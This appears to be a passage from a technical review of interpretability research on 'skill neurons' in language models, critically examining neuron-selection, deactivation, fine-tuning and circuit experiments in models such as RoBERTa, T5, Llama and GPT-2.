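Another approach is to leave every neuron running but let training change only the chosen ones. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, did this with Llama 2 7B and Bloom 7B1, a multilingual model of similar size. They scored each feedforward neuron by

R = |a × ∂L/∂a|

where a is the neuron's activation and L is the model's loss on the task. This estimates how much the loss would change if they set the activation to zero. They selected the top 10% for each of twelve tasks, six of classification and six of generation, such as writing summaries.

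In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model on several tasks and then deactivated either the selected neurons or the same number of random ones. In the other, they started from the original model and trained only the selected neurons or only random ones. The table gives average accuracy for classification and average ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, for generation.

| Condition | Llama, classification | Llama, generation | Bloom, classification | Bloom, generation |
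|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 87.7 | 45.6 | 85.7 | 43.5 |
| Random 10% deactivated | 84.8 | 42.3 | 83.9 | 41.1 |
| Task's 10% deactivated | 76.0 | 32.0 | 76.2 | 30.3 |
| Original model | 53.3 | 19.8 | 53.6 | 19.4 |
| Random 10% trained | 54.8 | 22.5 | 55.0 | 21.0 |
| Task's 10% trained | 83.2 | 37.0 | 81.2 | 34.2 |

Leng and Xiong's deactivation results are more convincing than those of Song and colleagues, whose models stopped giving usable answers. In Leng and Xiong's experiments, Llama still scored 84.6% on SST-2 without the neurons selected for that task. They also found that deactivating a task's neurons hurt that task more than any other task of the same kind.

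Training only the selected neurons gave Llama 87% of the fine-tuned model's improvement on classification and 67% on generation. This shows sufficiency in a weaker sense than the pruning tests do, because the other 90% of neurons still respond to the input. Like retraining a graft region, it shows where the model can learn a task, which may not be where the model performs it.

The score also favours neurons that are easy to train. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then for a single token

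a × ∂L/∂a = a(g·V) = V·(ag) = V·∂L/∂V

A neuron with a high score therefore tends to have a large loss gradient with respect to its output weights V. Training it should reduce the loss quickly, whether or not the original model used it for the task.

Training a random tenth of Llama's feedforward neurons improved classification by only 1.5 points. This control result is suspiciously weak, because those neurons have hundreds of millions of weights. Ben-Zaken and colleagues gained about 18 points in BERT-base by training only 36,864 bias terms.

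Leng and Xiong also used the selected neurons to reduce forgetting, the tendency of a model to get worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. When Llama learned four tasks in sequence, its final average accuracy was 47.1% if training on each task updated all the weights, and 71.3% if it updated only the neurons selected for that task. Training a separate model for each task gave 77.2%.

### Shared neurons and transfer between tasks

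If two tasks rely on the same neurons, training on one might help with the other. Su and colleagues tested a simple form of this by training a soft prompt on one task and using it unchanged on another. The prompts usually worked well on tasks of the same type, such as two kinds of sentiment analysis, but on other types they often did no better than random prompts. The best predictor of success was how much the neurons activated by the two tasks' prompts overlapped.

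Wang and colleagues improved this predictor by counting only the top 20% of skill neurons for the target task. The average rank correlation between neuron overlap and successful transfer rose from 0.53 to 0.71. Counting a random 20% of the 36,864 neurons probably would not have raised the correlation, since the overlap should be about the same as for the full set. But the most predictive neurons are mostly in the upper layers, so counting every neuron in those layers might work as well. The improvement is also not evidence that the skill neurons are sufficient for the task, because the full model still runs when only those neurons are counted.

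Leng and Xiong tested the effect of overlap more directly. They trained Llama on three classification tasks and tested it on three others, keeping the number of trained neurons fixed while changing how many of them were among those selected for the test tasks. Raising this overlap from 10% to 100% produced a small increase in accuracy whether 10% of neurons were trained (80.2% to 82.2%) or 50% (81.8% to 83.6%).

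The high starting score, 80.2% at 10% overlap, is harder to explain. Leng and Xiong describe filling the rest of the trained set at random from the remaining neurons, so most of the trained neurons should be random picks. But training random neurons in the earlier experiment averaged 54.3% on the same three test tasks. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the random picks came only from neurons already selected for the training tasks.

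Overlap did not guarantee transfer either. Training on classification tasks did not improve performance on generation tasks, however many neurons Leng and Xiong trained. They also compared the weights of different tasks' neurons in six fully fine-tuned models, and found that greater similarity correlated with better transfer, with coefficients between 0.79 and 0.97. But with only three models trained on classification and three on generation, any measure that separates the two groups could produce a high correlation.

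## When a label can be read from neurons the model does not need

A neuron's input weights determine whether its activation reveals the label, and its output weights determine what it does to the answer. A neuron can reveal the label just because Kᵢ lines up with u, the direction that represents the label in the hidden state (the vector that one layer passes to the next). But if its activation changes by a small amount Δa, the model's score for an answer changes by about

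Δa × (Vᵢ·g)

where g is the gradient of that score with respect to the layer's output. Kᵢ doesn't appear in this expression. If Vᵢ is nearly perpendicular to g, a neuron can predict the label very well and have almost no effect on the answer.

A search through thousands of neurons can find a very predictive one even in a layer that makes no use of the label. Suppose a layer's weights are random, the label moves the hidden state ten units one way or the other along u, and everything else varies with a standard deviation of one unit in each of 768 dimensions. A typical neuron would then separate the labels with about 60% accuracy, but the best of 3,072 would reach about 90%. That neuron's output weights would also be random, so it would be as likely to push the answer the wrong way as the right way. These figures are not estimates for RoBERTa, whose weights are not random.

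Neuroscientists faced a similar problem with cells that respond to faces. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes how they needed lesions, drugs and electrical stimulation to establish that these cells contribute to seeing faces.

### Encoded information and used information

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) tested whether the units that best encode a property are also the ones a model uses. Its "neurons" are the 768 dimensions of a word's hidden vector, not feedforward neurons. The paper studied grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender in nine languages, mainly in M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT.

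They ranked the dimensions in three ways. Linear uses the weights of a linear classifier trained to predict the property. Gaussian adds one dimension at a time, always choosing the one that most improves a classifier that assumes normally distributed values. Probeless needs no classifier and ranks dimensions by how much their average values differ between labels.

Researchers usually judge such a ranking by how well a classifier does with its top dimensions, but this can be misleading. In some cases the Gaussian classifier did better with randomly chosen dimensions, or even with those at the bottom of a ranking, than the linear classifier did with the top dimensions from its own ranking. One reason is that the Gaussian classifier was better at memorising which words go with which labels.

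Antverg and Belinkov then changed the top-ranked dimensions and let the remaining layers predict the word. They either set the dimensions to zero or moved them towards the average for a different label:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + αᵢ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)

Here q is the average vector for the word's own label, q′ is the average for the other label, and αᵢ falls from 8 for the top-ranked dimension to 0 for the lowest. Ideally, the word stays the same and only the property changes, so "sleeps" becomes "slept".

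For Spanish gender in layer 2, setting the top 50 Probeless dimensions to zero made only 1% of predictions wrong, and none of these was the right word with the wrong gender. Shifting the values of the same dimensions instead made 49% wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word with the wrong gender. In most tests, 200 to 400 of the 768 dimensions could be set to zero without causing more errors. So shifting dimensions could change the model's predictions even when the model did not need those dimensions. The task was unusually easy, though, because the original word was visible in the input and the model only had to reproduce it.

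The table shows the percentage of all predictions in which moving the dimensions in layer 12 changed only the property. The number in brackets is how many dimensions were moved before moving more stopped helping.

| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51 (60) | 41 (120) | 46 (30) |
| Spanish number | 23 (150) | 16 (140) | 40 (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26 (130) | 16 (110) | 35 (60) |

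Of the three rankings, Gaussian was the best for reading properties from a few dimensions but the worst for changing the output. Probeless often did best at changing the output, although it was usually behind the others for reading.

Part of Probeless's advantage comes from how the intervention works. The intervention moves each dimension in proportion to the difference between the labels' averages, and Probeless selects the dimensions where this difference is largest, so the hidden state moves further. The top dimension also moves by eight times the normal difference between labels. A large effect from a change this big shows that later layers respond to these dimensions, but not how much they depend on them at ordinary values.

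### The search repeated in T5

Ackermann and Ohmer tested feedforward neurons in RoBERTa-base and T5-base. T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. The soft prompt enters the encoder, so they could score only the encoder's neurons. They used eight ordinary datasets, QNLI and seven others covering paraphrases, sentiment and ethical judgement. For each model and dataset, they used five prompts, one from the code Su and colleagues released and four they trained themselves.

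T5's best neurons matched the model's accuracy on some datasets and fell slightly short on others, perhaps because the decoder contains better ones. As in RoBERTa, the neuron rankings were similar across datasets of the same type and much less similar across different types.

They then set the activations of the top 1% to 15% of neurons to zero. They chose this over adding noise because T5's activations are much larger than RoBERTa's, so the same noise would disturb the two models differently. In both models, accuracy fell further on every dataset than when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. Even the top 1% in RoBERTa is 369 neurons, so this doesn't show whether the best one or two matter by themselves.

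The comparison with random neurons is weaker evidence in T5. Suppressing random neurons hardly affected the model, which Ackermann and Ohmer attribute to its sparse activations: many of those neurons were inactive anyway. Almost any set of active neurons might therefore look important by comparison. A better control would be neurons that are just as active but less predictive. In RoBERTa, suppressing random neurons sometimes hurt performance considerably, but suppressing the predictive ones still hurt it more.

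### Adversarial data

The models behaved differently on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail without changing the correct label. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) made such examples from several GLUE tasks, for instance by writing "foolish" as "fo01ish" or adding a random web address. They ran their automatic attacks against BERT and RoBERTa models and kept only the examples that also fooled the models they had not attacked directly.

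Ackermann and Ohmer tested their prompts on three of these datasets without retraining. The accuracies are percentages, with standard deviations across the five prompts.

| Task | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, ordinary | T5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (paraphrases) | 87.1 ± 0.2 | 37.2 ± 4.1 | 88.7 ± 1.1 | 59.2 ± 8.0 |
| QNLI | 90.4 ± 0.2 | 45.1 ± 3.5 | 92.4 ± 0.2 | 60.1 ± 3.1 |
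| SST-2 | 98.7 ± 2.6 | 45.3 ± 4.5 | 94.0 ± 0.4 | 45.4 ± 3.3 |

(The 98.7% is suspiciously high, since RoBERTa-base scores 94.8% on SST-2 with full fine-tuning.)

RoBERTa scored below 50% on all three adversarial sets. Most of the examples were included because similar models get them wrong, which helps explain the low scores. Ackermann and Ohmer think this selection is probably also why T5 did better. T5 scored 59.2% on the paraphrase set, but always choosing the most common label would score about as well, since 59% of the examples have it. T5's clearest advantage is therefore on QNLI.

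They also compared how each model's neurons ranked on the ordinary and adversarial versions of a task. The rank correlations were between 0.57 and 0.84 in T5 and between −0.01 and 0.07 in RoBERTa.

Next they swapped the neuron lists, suppressing the neurons found on ordinary data while testing on adversarial data, and the reverse. In T5, both swaps lowered accuracy on the paraphrase task and QNLI more than suppressing random neurons did. In RoBERTa, the swaps lowered accuracy no more than suppressing random neurons did, and sometimes less.

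Ackermann and Ohmer conclude only that a model's robustness may be related to its ability to keep activating the relevant skill neurons on adversarial data. T5's SST-2 result is a problem even for this claim. T5's neuron rankings for the original and adversarial versions had a correlation of at least 0.57, but its accuracy on the adversarial version was 45.4%, nearly the same as RoBERTa's.

Another possible explanation for RoBERTa's results is that a skill neuron follows the model's answer, whether right or wrong. When the model is right 45% of the time, the neuron's accuracy is also 45%, which gives a predictivity of 55%. The neuron would then fall far down the ranking even though it still tracked the model's answer just as closely. Suppressing it might even prevent some wrong answers, which would explain why suppressing the swapped lists sometimes did less harm than suppressing random neurons.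 Comparing the neurons' activations with the model's answers instead of the correct labels would test this.

### How much luck such small datasets allow

Hugging Face's *Adversarial GLUE* page lists only 78 examples for the paraphrase task and 148 each for QNLI and SST-2. On datasets this small, choosing the best of 100 prompt tokens can make a useless neuron look predictive.

Ackermann and Ohmer do not estimate this effect, but the same kind of calculation as for SST-2 gives a rough figure. If a neuron guesses at random and independently on each of the 100 tokens, its best accuracy, counting both directions, lies on average about 2.75 standard deviations from 50%. Its expected predictivity on n examples is therefore

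50 + 2.75 × 50/√n

| Dataset | Examples | Expected predictivity of a useless neuron | T5's accuracy | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial QQP | 78 | 66% | 59.2% | 37.2% |
| Adversarial QNLI | 148 | 61% | 60.1% | 45.1% |
| Adversarial SST-2 | 148 | 61% | 45.4% | 45.3% |

With the 13,470 development examples that the original skill-neuron experiments used for SST-2, the expected figure would be only 51%.

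Averaging over five prompts does not remove this inflation, because it affects all five scores in the same way. These figures are for a typical useless neuron. By chance, the highest-scoring of 36,864 such neurons would average about 70% on the paraphrase set and 65% on the other two.

Assuming independence exaggerates the effect, since a neuron's activations on different prompt tokens are probably similar. But even if the 100 tokens were equivalent to only ten independent ones, a useless neuron would still average 61% on the paraphrase set and 58% on the others.

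This helps explain why Ackermann and Ohmer found that almost every neuron's predictivity on the adversarial data was higher than the model's accuracy. The predictivity measure also credits neurons that respond in the opposite direction, but they ruled this out as the cause. They suggested that some predictive neurons may not encode the skill or that the model may not use them. Luck in choosing the token is a simpler explanation for most of these neurons.

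Luck could also explain RoBERTa's near-zero correlations, since a ranking made mostly of noise will not match any other. It would not explain T5's high correlations on the same small datasets, but inactive neurons may partly do so. A neuron that is always inactive scores 50% on the balanced datasets because no token can raise its score by chance. Active neurons can score higher by chance, so the inactive ones end up at the bottom of both rankings. If the same half of all neurons were inactive in both rankings and the rest were in random order, the rank correlation would still be about 0.86.

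Ackermann and Ohmer recognised that sparse activations raise T5's correlations. After they adjusted for T5's generally higher values, its ordinary and adversarial rankings still matched much better than RoBERTa's. T5's rankings also differed between unrelated tasks, which wouldn't happen if inactive neurons alone explained the correlations. So some of T5's consistency is probably real, but less than a correlation of 0.84 suggests.

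### Subject areas and languages

In chat models, too, a label can be read from neurons the model does not need. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) searched the 939,008 feedforward neurons in Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B for ones devoted to particular subjects or languages. The subjects were quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The languages were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

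They measured a neuron's selectivity for one of the four subjects, or one of the four languages, as a share of its activity:

share(d) = M_d / (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄)

M_d is the neuron's average absolute activation on domain d. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for each domain. A share above 60% means that M_d for one domain is more than 4.5 times the average M_d of the other three.

No neuron passed 60% for any subject, although a linear probe could identify the subject with over 85% accuracy. For languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons passed.

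Armstrong and colleagues then set the activations of the 2% of neurons most selective for each domain to zero and measured the harm. From this they subtracted the harm done by zeroing the same number of random neurons. The table gives the range of this difference across the three models.

| Neurons suppressed | Measure | Harm to their own domain | Harm to the other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject neurons | Fall in accuracy | 0.121 to 0.181 | 0.031 to 0.076 |
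| Language or code neurons | Rise in loss, in nats | 1.82 to 3.37 | −0.060 to 0.006 |

Each one-nat rise in loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. Suppressing the Chinese neurons in Mistral had the largest effect, raising the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 nats and so multiplying perplexity by more than 5,000. The same intervention raised perplexity on English text by only about 1%.

Suppressing a subject's neurons had a somewhat selective effect, though the paper describes the subject results as "flat". Accuracy probably fell by 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and by 3 to 8 on the others. This assumes the paper reports accuracy as fractions, because a drop of 0.121 percentage points would be less than one question on a test of this size. No model lost more than 2.4 times as much accuracy on the target subject as on the others, so the effect was far less selective than for languages.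 Accuracy and loss are also hard to compare, because multiple-choice accuracy should stop falling near the level of guessing, while loss can keep rising.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Chinese and English text consist mostly of different tokens, so training could adjust different neurons for each, whereas questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models on different mixtures of data.

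Even the language neurons had more than one use. Suppressing the code neurons lowered accuracy on school maths problems written in English by 16 to 24 points more than suppressing random neurons. In Llama, suppressing the Chinese neurons also lowered accuracy on the same problems by 10 points, but the smaller differences are uncertain because there were only 150 problems.

Earlier work on language-selective neurons also found that neurons can be active for a language without being needed for it. As Armstrong and colleagues describe it, a 2024 method called LAPE picked neurons by how likely they were to be active in each language. In 2026, the developers of another method, CRANE, found that removing LAPE's neurons had almost no language-specific effect, and that choosing neurons by their relevance to the output worked much better. Armstrong and colleagues also chose neurons by activity, but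 still found very large effects. Activity can evidently be a good guide to which neurons a model needs for a language, depending on how researchers measure that activity.

None of this rules out skill neurons for subjects, because a subject area is not a task label. A prompt-tuned RoBERTa has to output "Positive" or "Negative", but a chat model can answer a biology question without naming the subject. Suppressing the biomedical neurons tested whether the model could still answer biomedical questions, but did not test whether it could still recognise them as biomedical.

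Share of activity, like the selectivity index, differs from predictivity. A neuron identifies biology questions perfectly if its activations are always close to 3 for those questions and close to 2 for all others, but its share is only 33%. Feedforward neurons can reveal topics, as the AG News result for Llama 2 7B showed.

### Single neurons or learned directions

The probe that identified subjects used a direction, a weighted combination of many values, instead of a single neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a shift in research from neurons towards directions and other "features", because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. If a model represents a label along a direction spanning many neurons, a list of the neurons that best predict it may capture only part of that representation.

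*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for learned directions. This benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model represents a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The tester copies the supposed representation from one prompt into the model's run on another and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses supervised training to find directions, performed best.

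Learned units did not always do better than the original ones. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, sparse autoencoders did no better than "neurons". Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The benchmark's "neurons" are dimensions of a hidden vector, so the result is weak evidence about feedforward neurons.

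Directions may not be the best choice either. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a method called MFA to describe activations by their position within local regions of activation space. MFA beat the other unsupervised methods on the same benchmark. In Llama 3.1 8B, it beat DAS on a task about continents and came within two points of DAS on the other tasks.

The strongest case for neurons comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". For a set C, they held all other units at their average values and calculated

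faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every unit held at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means C is sufficient. To test whether C is necessary, they instead held C at its averages and applied the same formula to everything outside C. The ideal result for this test is 0.

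About 200 feedforward neurons came close to the ideal on both tests and did as well as features from sparse autoencoders. Sets of dimensions from the feedforward layer's output had to be about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the non-linear function f acts on each feedforward neuron separately, which makes individual neurons meaningful units, unlike output dimensions. Earlier comparisons mostly used the output dimensions, so they may have made neurons look worse than they are.

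The neurons matched the autoencoder features only after Arora and colleagues switched to a better estimate of each unit's effect. Their test sentences also follow simple templates. The claim that 200 neurons work together is much weaker than the claim that one neuron holds a skill.

A larger search suggests that small groups of neurons account for some behaviours but not most. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used ten million prompts to find groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. They then tested these groups, of up to 128 neurons each, on new prompts. On 10.3% of the new prompts, some group was both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

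One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured changes in the model's next-word probabilities with KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. They also tried keeping those six, plus four neurons that rank among the most important for more than 20% of prompts, and removing the other 86,000 or so in those layers. The median divergence was then only 0.053.

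No single neuron in this group was necessary. With only the group and those four other neurons left running in the six layers, removing any one of the group's six neurons left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. This was true even of the strongest neuron, although keeping it alone lowered the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

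Neurons also have the practical advantage that reading them requires no second model and researchers can remove the same neurons they read. Wilam (2026) points this out in *Calibrated concept profiles* without taking a side on which unit is better. Wilam's method measures how neurons respond to a programming construct such as a "for" loop, then subtracts their response to the same word in other roles, such as in a comment. It repeats the measurement with a second set of prompts to estimate the noise. Both steps would be useful for skill neurons, especially on datasets with only 78 examples.

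## Whether skill neurons exist before tuning

Wang and colleagues conclude that skill neurons most likely form during pretraining, and that prompt tuning only makes them easier to observe. Prompt tuning suits this question because it can change a neuron's inputs but not its weights.

A little algebra separates what was there before tuning from what tuning adds. Let Δ be the average vector that reaches a neuron on positive sentences minus the average on negative ones. Leaving aside the non-linear function f, the neuron's average activations for the two labels differ by Δ·K. If tuning changes Δ to Δ′ and K to K′, the new difference is

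Δ′·K′ = Δ·K + (Δ′ − Δ)·K + Δ′·(K′ − K)

The first term is the difference that existed before tuning. The second comes from changes in the neuron's inputs, and the third from changes in its own input weights. Under prompt tuning, the third term is always zero, so only the first two need to be distinguished.

### Searching without a tuned prompt

Wang and colleagues repeated the neuron search with untrained prompts, using either random vectors or human-written text. As a control, they also searched a RoBERTa with random weights. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the top neuron, or of the top two for the three-label tasks (Tweet and MNLI). The last column repeats the results after prompt tuning.

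| Task | Guessing | Random weights | Random prompt | Written prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 58.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 92.0 |
| Tweet | 33.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 32.2 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 74.7 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| AG News, two topics | 50.0 | 62.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia, two topics | 50.0 | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

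The written prompt accounted for about four-fifths of the gap between the random model and the tuned one on SST-2 (30.5 of 38.8 points), but about a fifth on MNLI (8.3 of 42.5 points). Wang and colleagues treat all the untuned scores as evidence that pretraining generates skill neurons, and they do not discuss this difference. Their conclusion fits the topic tasks very well and film reviews fairly well. It fits QNLI less well, since at least half of the improvement there needed a tuned prompt, and MNLI badly.

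Tweet is an exception among the sentiment tasks. Its untuned neurons did no better than always answering "neutral".

The low MNLI scores don't show that the pretrained model lacks the relevant information. The information may be spread over many neurons, whereas the score uses only two. It may also be present at the word positions but not reach an untrained prompt. Or the model may not compare the two sentences in the right way without a tuned prompt. Reading more neurons, at more positions, would help distinguish these explanations.

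The search used labelled sentences to pick the neuron, so a high SST-2 score such as 83.3% means that someone with labels could find a predictive neuron, but not that the untuned model could classify reviews.

More importantly, the table doesn't show whether the same neuron scores highest each time. The neuron that scored 83.3% with a written prompt might be unremarkable after tuning, and the one that reached 91.6% might have started near 50%. Wang and colleagues compared the neuron rankings from different label words but don't report the same comparison between tuned and untuned prompts. A much more direct test would be to take the best neurons after tuning and look up their earlier scores.

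### Adapters and BitFit

The second piece of evidence comes from models that never had a soft prompt. Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa with adapters and, separately, with BitFit, then repeated the noise test using the neuron rankings from prompt tuning. Accuracy again fell faster when they disturbed neurons in ranked order than in random order. Neurons ranked on a task of the same type also mattered more than neurons ranked on other tasks.

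So the neurons' importance doesn't depend on a particular trained prompt, or even on having prompt positions. Three ways of adapting RoBERTa seem to rely on some of the same neurons, as one would expect if those neurons were already useful before tuning.

Part of the agreement could simply come from the output weights, which are identical in all three models. A neuron that is sensitive to noise just because its output weights are large will probably be sensitive in all of them. This can't easily explain why the ranking from a related task does the most damage, but it could explain some of the gap from random neurons.

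Adapters and BitFit also leave K and V frozen, so the third term in the equation is still zero and tuning has to use the model's existing neurons. Wang and colleagues say that the skill neurons themselves stay unchanged, which is not quite true of BitFit, because it changes their thresholds. Adapters contain small neurons of their own, which could learn something new without changing the original ones. None of these experiments covers full fine-tuning, where training can change K and V directly.

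### Full fine-tuning can reuse what is there

Under full fine-tuning, all three terms can contribute. Training could reuse a neuron nearly unchanged, change its inputs, or turn it into a new detector. Most research on this studies other models, and often components larger than neurons.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) report the best-known case of reuse in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They told Llama 7B what was in each of seven boxes, then asked what one of them contained. They found that 72 attention heads, which move information between tokens, form a circuit (a set of components that together perform a task). They tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, holding all other heads at their average outputs. Accuracies are in per cent, and guessing scores 14%.

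| Model | Further training | Whole model | Same 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of heads scored at most 1%. The original circuit therefore accounts for most of the fully fine-tuned model's performance, but not all of it. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new search for circuits in the two arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The extra heads did the same kinds of jobs as the original ones.

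This is good evidence of reuse, but it has two limits. The arithmetic training didn't require the model to keep track of boxes, so there was little reason for a new mechanism for that to develop. Prakash and colleagues also left every feedforward layer running, so the result doesn't show which neurons the models used.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined neurons in small transformers trained on artificial strings. One model learned in pretraining to count how often a letter such as "a" appeared. They then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead, using strings in which "b" often appeared exactly once more than "a". The model could get those strings right by counting "a" and adding one.

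The model seems to have learned the new skill roughly as a small change on top of its old ability to count "a", which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". When "b" had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate was low, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and damaged the new skill. The shortcut makes a wrapper unusually likely here, so these strings are a favourable case for their idea.

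A similar pattern appeared in models that write simple children's stories. One form of fine-tuning cut the share of stories with a plot twist to 12%, but 30 steps of retraining on twists raised it to 56%. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after the same number of steps. Fine-tuning had evidently hidden much of the ability without deleting it.

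For individual neurons in larger models, the broadest evidence is from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. These models divide each feedforward layer into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Zhou and colleagues ranked the neurons by

importance = √(Σ (p·a)²) × ‖V‖, summing over the tokens

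where p is the weight that the model gives to the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activation and V is its output weights. They compared the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints, or saved stages of training, in three families of open models. The median rank correlations were between 0.842 and 0.939 during pretraining, and 0.997 or 0.998 during the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

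So the important neurons mostly stay important through the later training. But small changes between neighbouring checkpoints can add up, and the correlations also depend on how far apart the checkpoints are. A neuron's function could also change without its importance changing. After training, it could respond to entirely different text and keep its place in the ranking, as long as its contributions stayed about as large.

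### Changing what feeds a neuron

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) give the clearest demonstration of changed inputs in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to favour one over the other. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then picked the 128 neurons whose output weights pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

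Training hardly changed the toxic neurons' input and output weights. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after training was above 0.99, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. But the neurons were less active on the same prompts because their input vectors had shifted away from the directions that activate them.

Lee and colleagues traced this shift to many tiny changes in the output weights of neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons were inactive on the toxic prompts, but GELU gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation instead of exactly zero. Each weight change therefore had a small effect in the opposite direction, and thousands of these effects added up.

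This corresponds mainly to the second term of the equation. A cosine similarity of 0.99 doesn't quite rule out the third term, since it allows a change about 14% as long as the original vector. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why the weights changed so little. Ordinary fine-tuning on labels usually has no such penalty.

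In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much these neurons matter in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to those neurons' averages after DPO. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the network, with 52% to 58% of neurons in each model shifting in the direction that lowers toxicity.

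Giving all the neurons in that majority their new activations reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and somewhat less than DPO did in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A larger reduction than DPO's is not surprising, because this intervention leaves out the neurons whose shifts raised toxicity. The most toxic neurons did become less active, but a list of them would have missed most of what training did.

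Fine-tuning on an ordinary labelled task also changes the inputs to neurons. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on several tasks and compared its hidden states before and after. After training on 2,000 examples from MultiNLI, the dataset behind MNLI, the hidden states at layer 22 of 26 had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 to the originals. Chopra then passed both sets of states through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. The resulting features had a similarity of only 0.557, compared with about 0.71 after training on school maths or on refusing harmful requests.

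The autoencoder is a useful stand-in for neurons because each of its features, like a neuron, compares the hidden state with a fixed set of weights and responds above a threshold. Those weights stayed frozen, so the features changed only because their inputs did. A similarity of 0.960 allows a change 28% as long as the original vector, which makes the contrast with 0.557 less surprising. Chopra's comparison doesn't show how Gemma's own neurons responded, or whether the changed features improved its answers.

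Prakash and colleagues studied a task that the original model could already do reasonably well. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately used arithmetic tasks that the original models, with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters, did badly. It compared circuits during training and found that the connections between components changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Full fine-tuning and LoRA gave similar results.

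This suggests that training mostly rewires existing components, but the comparison is biased toward that conclusion. A component can stay in a circuit while most of its connections change, so connections have more room to vary. Wang, Hu and colleagues also studied whole components, and new detectors could form inside a feedforward layer without changing the list of components.

### Whether training builds new detectors

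Fine-tuning can create a new feature detector in at least one very simple kind of network. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) fine-tunes such networks on a problem that requires one feature missing from pretraining. Because the problem is artificial, the correct direction for that feature is known, so one can check whether any neuron's input weights point along it.

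After 5,000 passes through the data, two of the training methods had produced a neuron that matched the new feature almost perfectly, but plain full fine-tuning had not. Another method, LP-FT, partly learned the feature, but only late in training, after its lowest test error at pass 160. So a network can improve at a new task before it has a detector for the new feature, and whether it ever gets one depends on how it is trained.

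Jain and colleagues' counting models give less direct evidence for the same conclusion. When "b" had been rare in pretraining, a model learned to count it properly only if the learning rate was high enough and the shortcut sometimes failed. Such a model had probably formed something beyond a wrapper, but Jain and colleagues did not trace it to the input weights of particular neurons.

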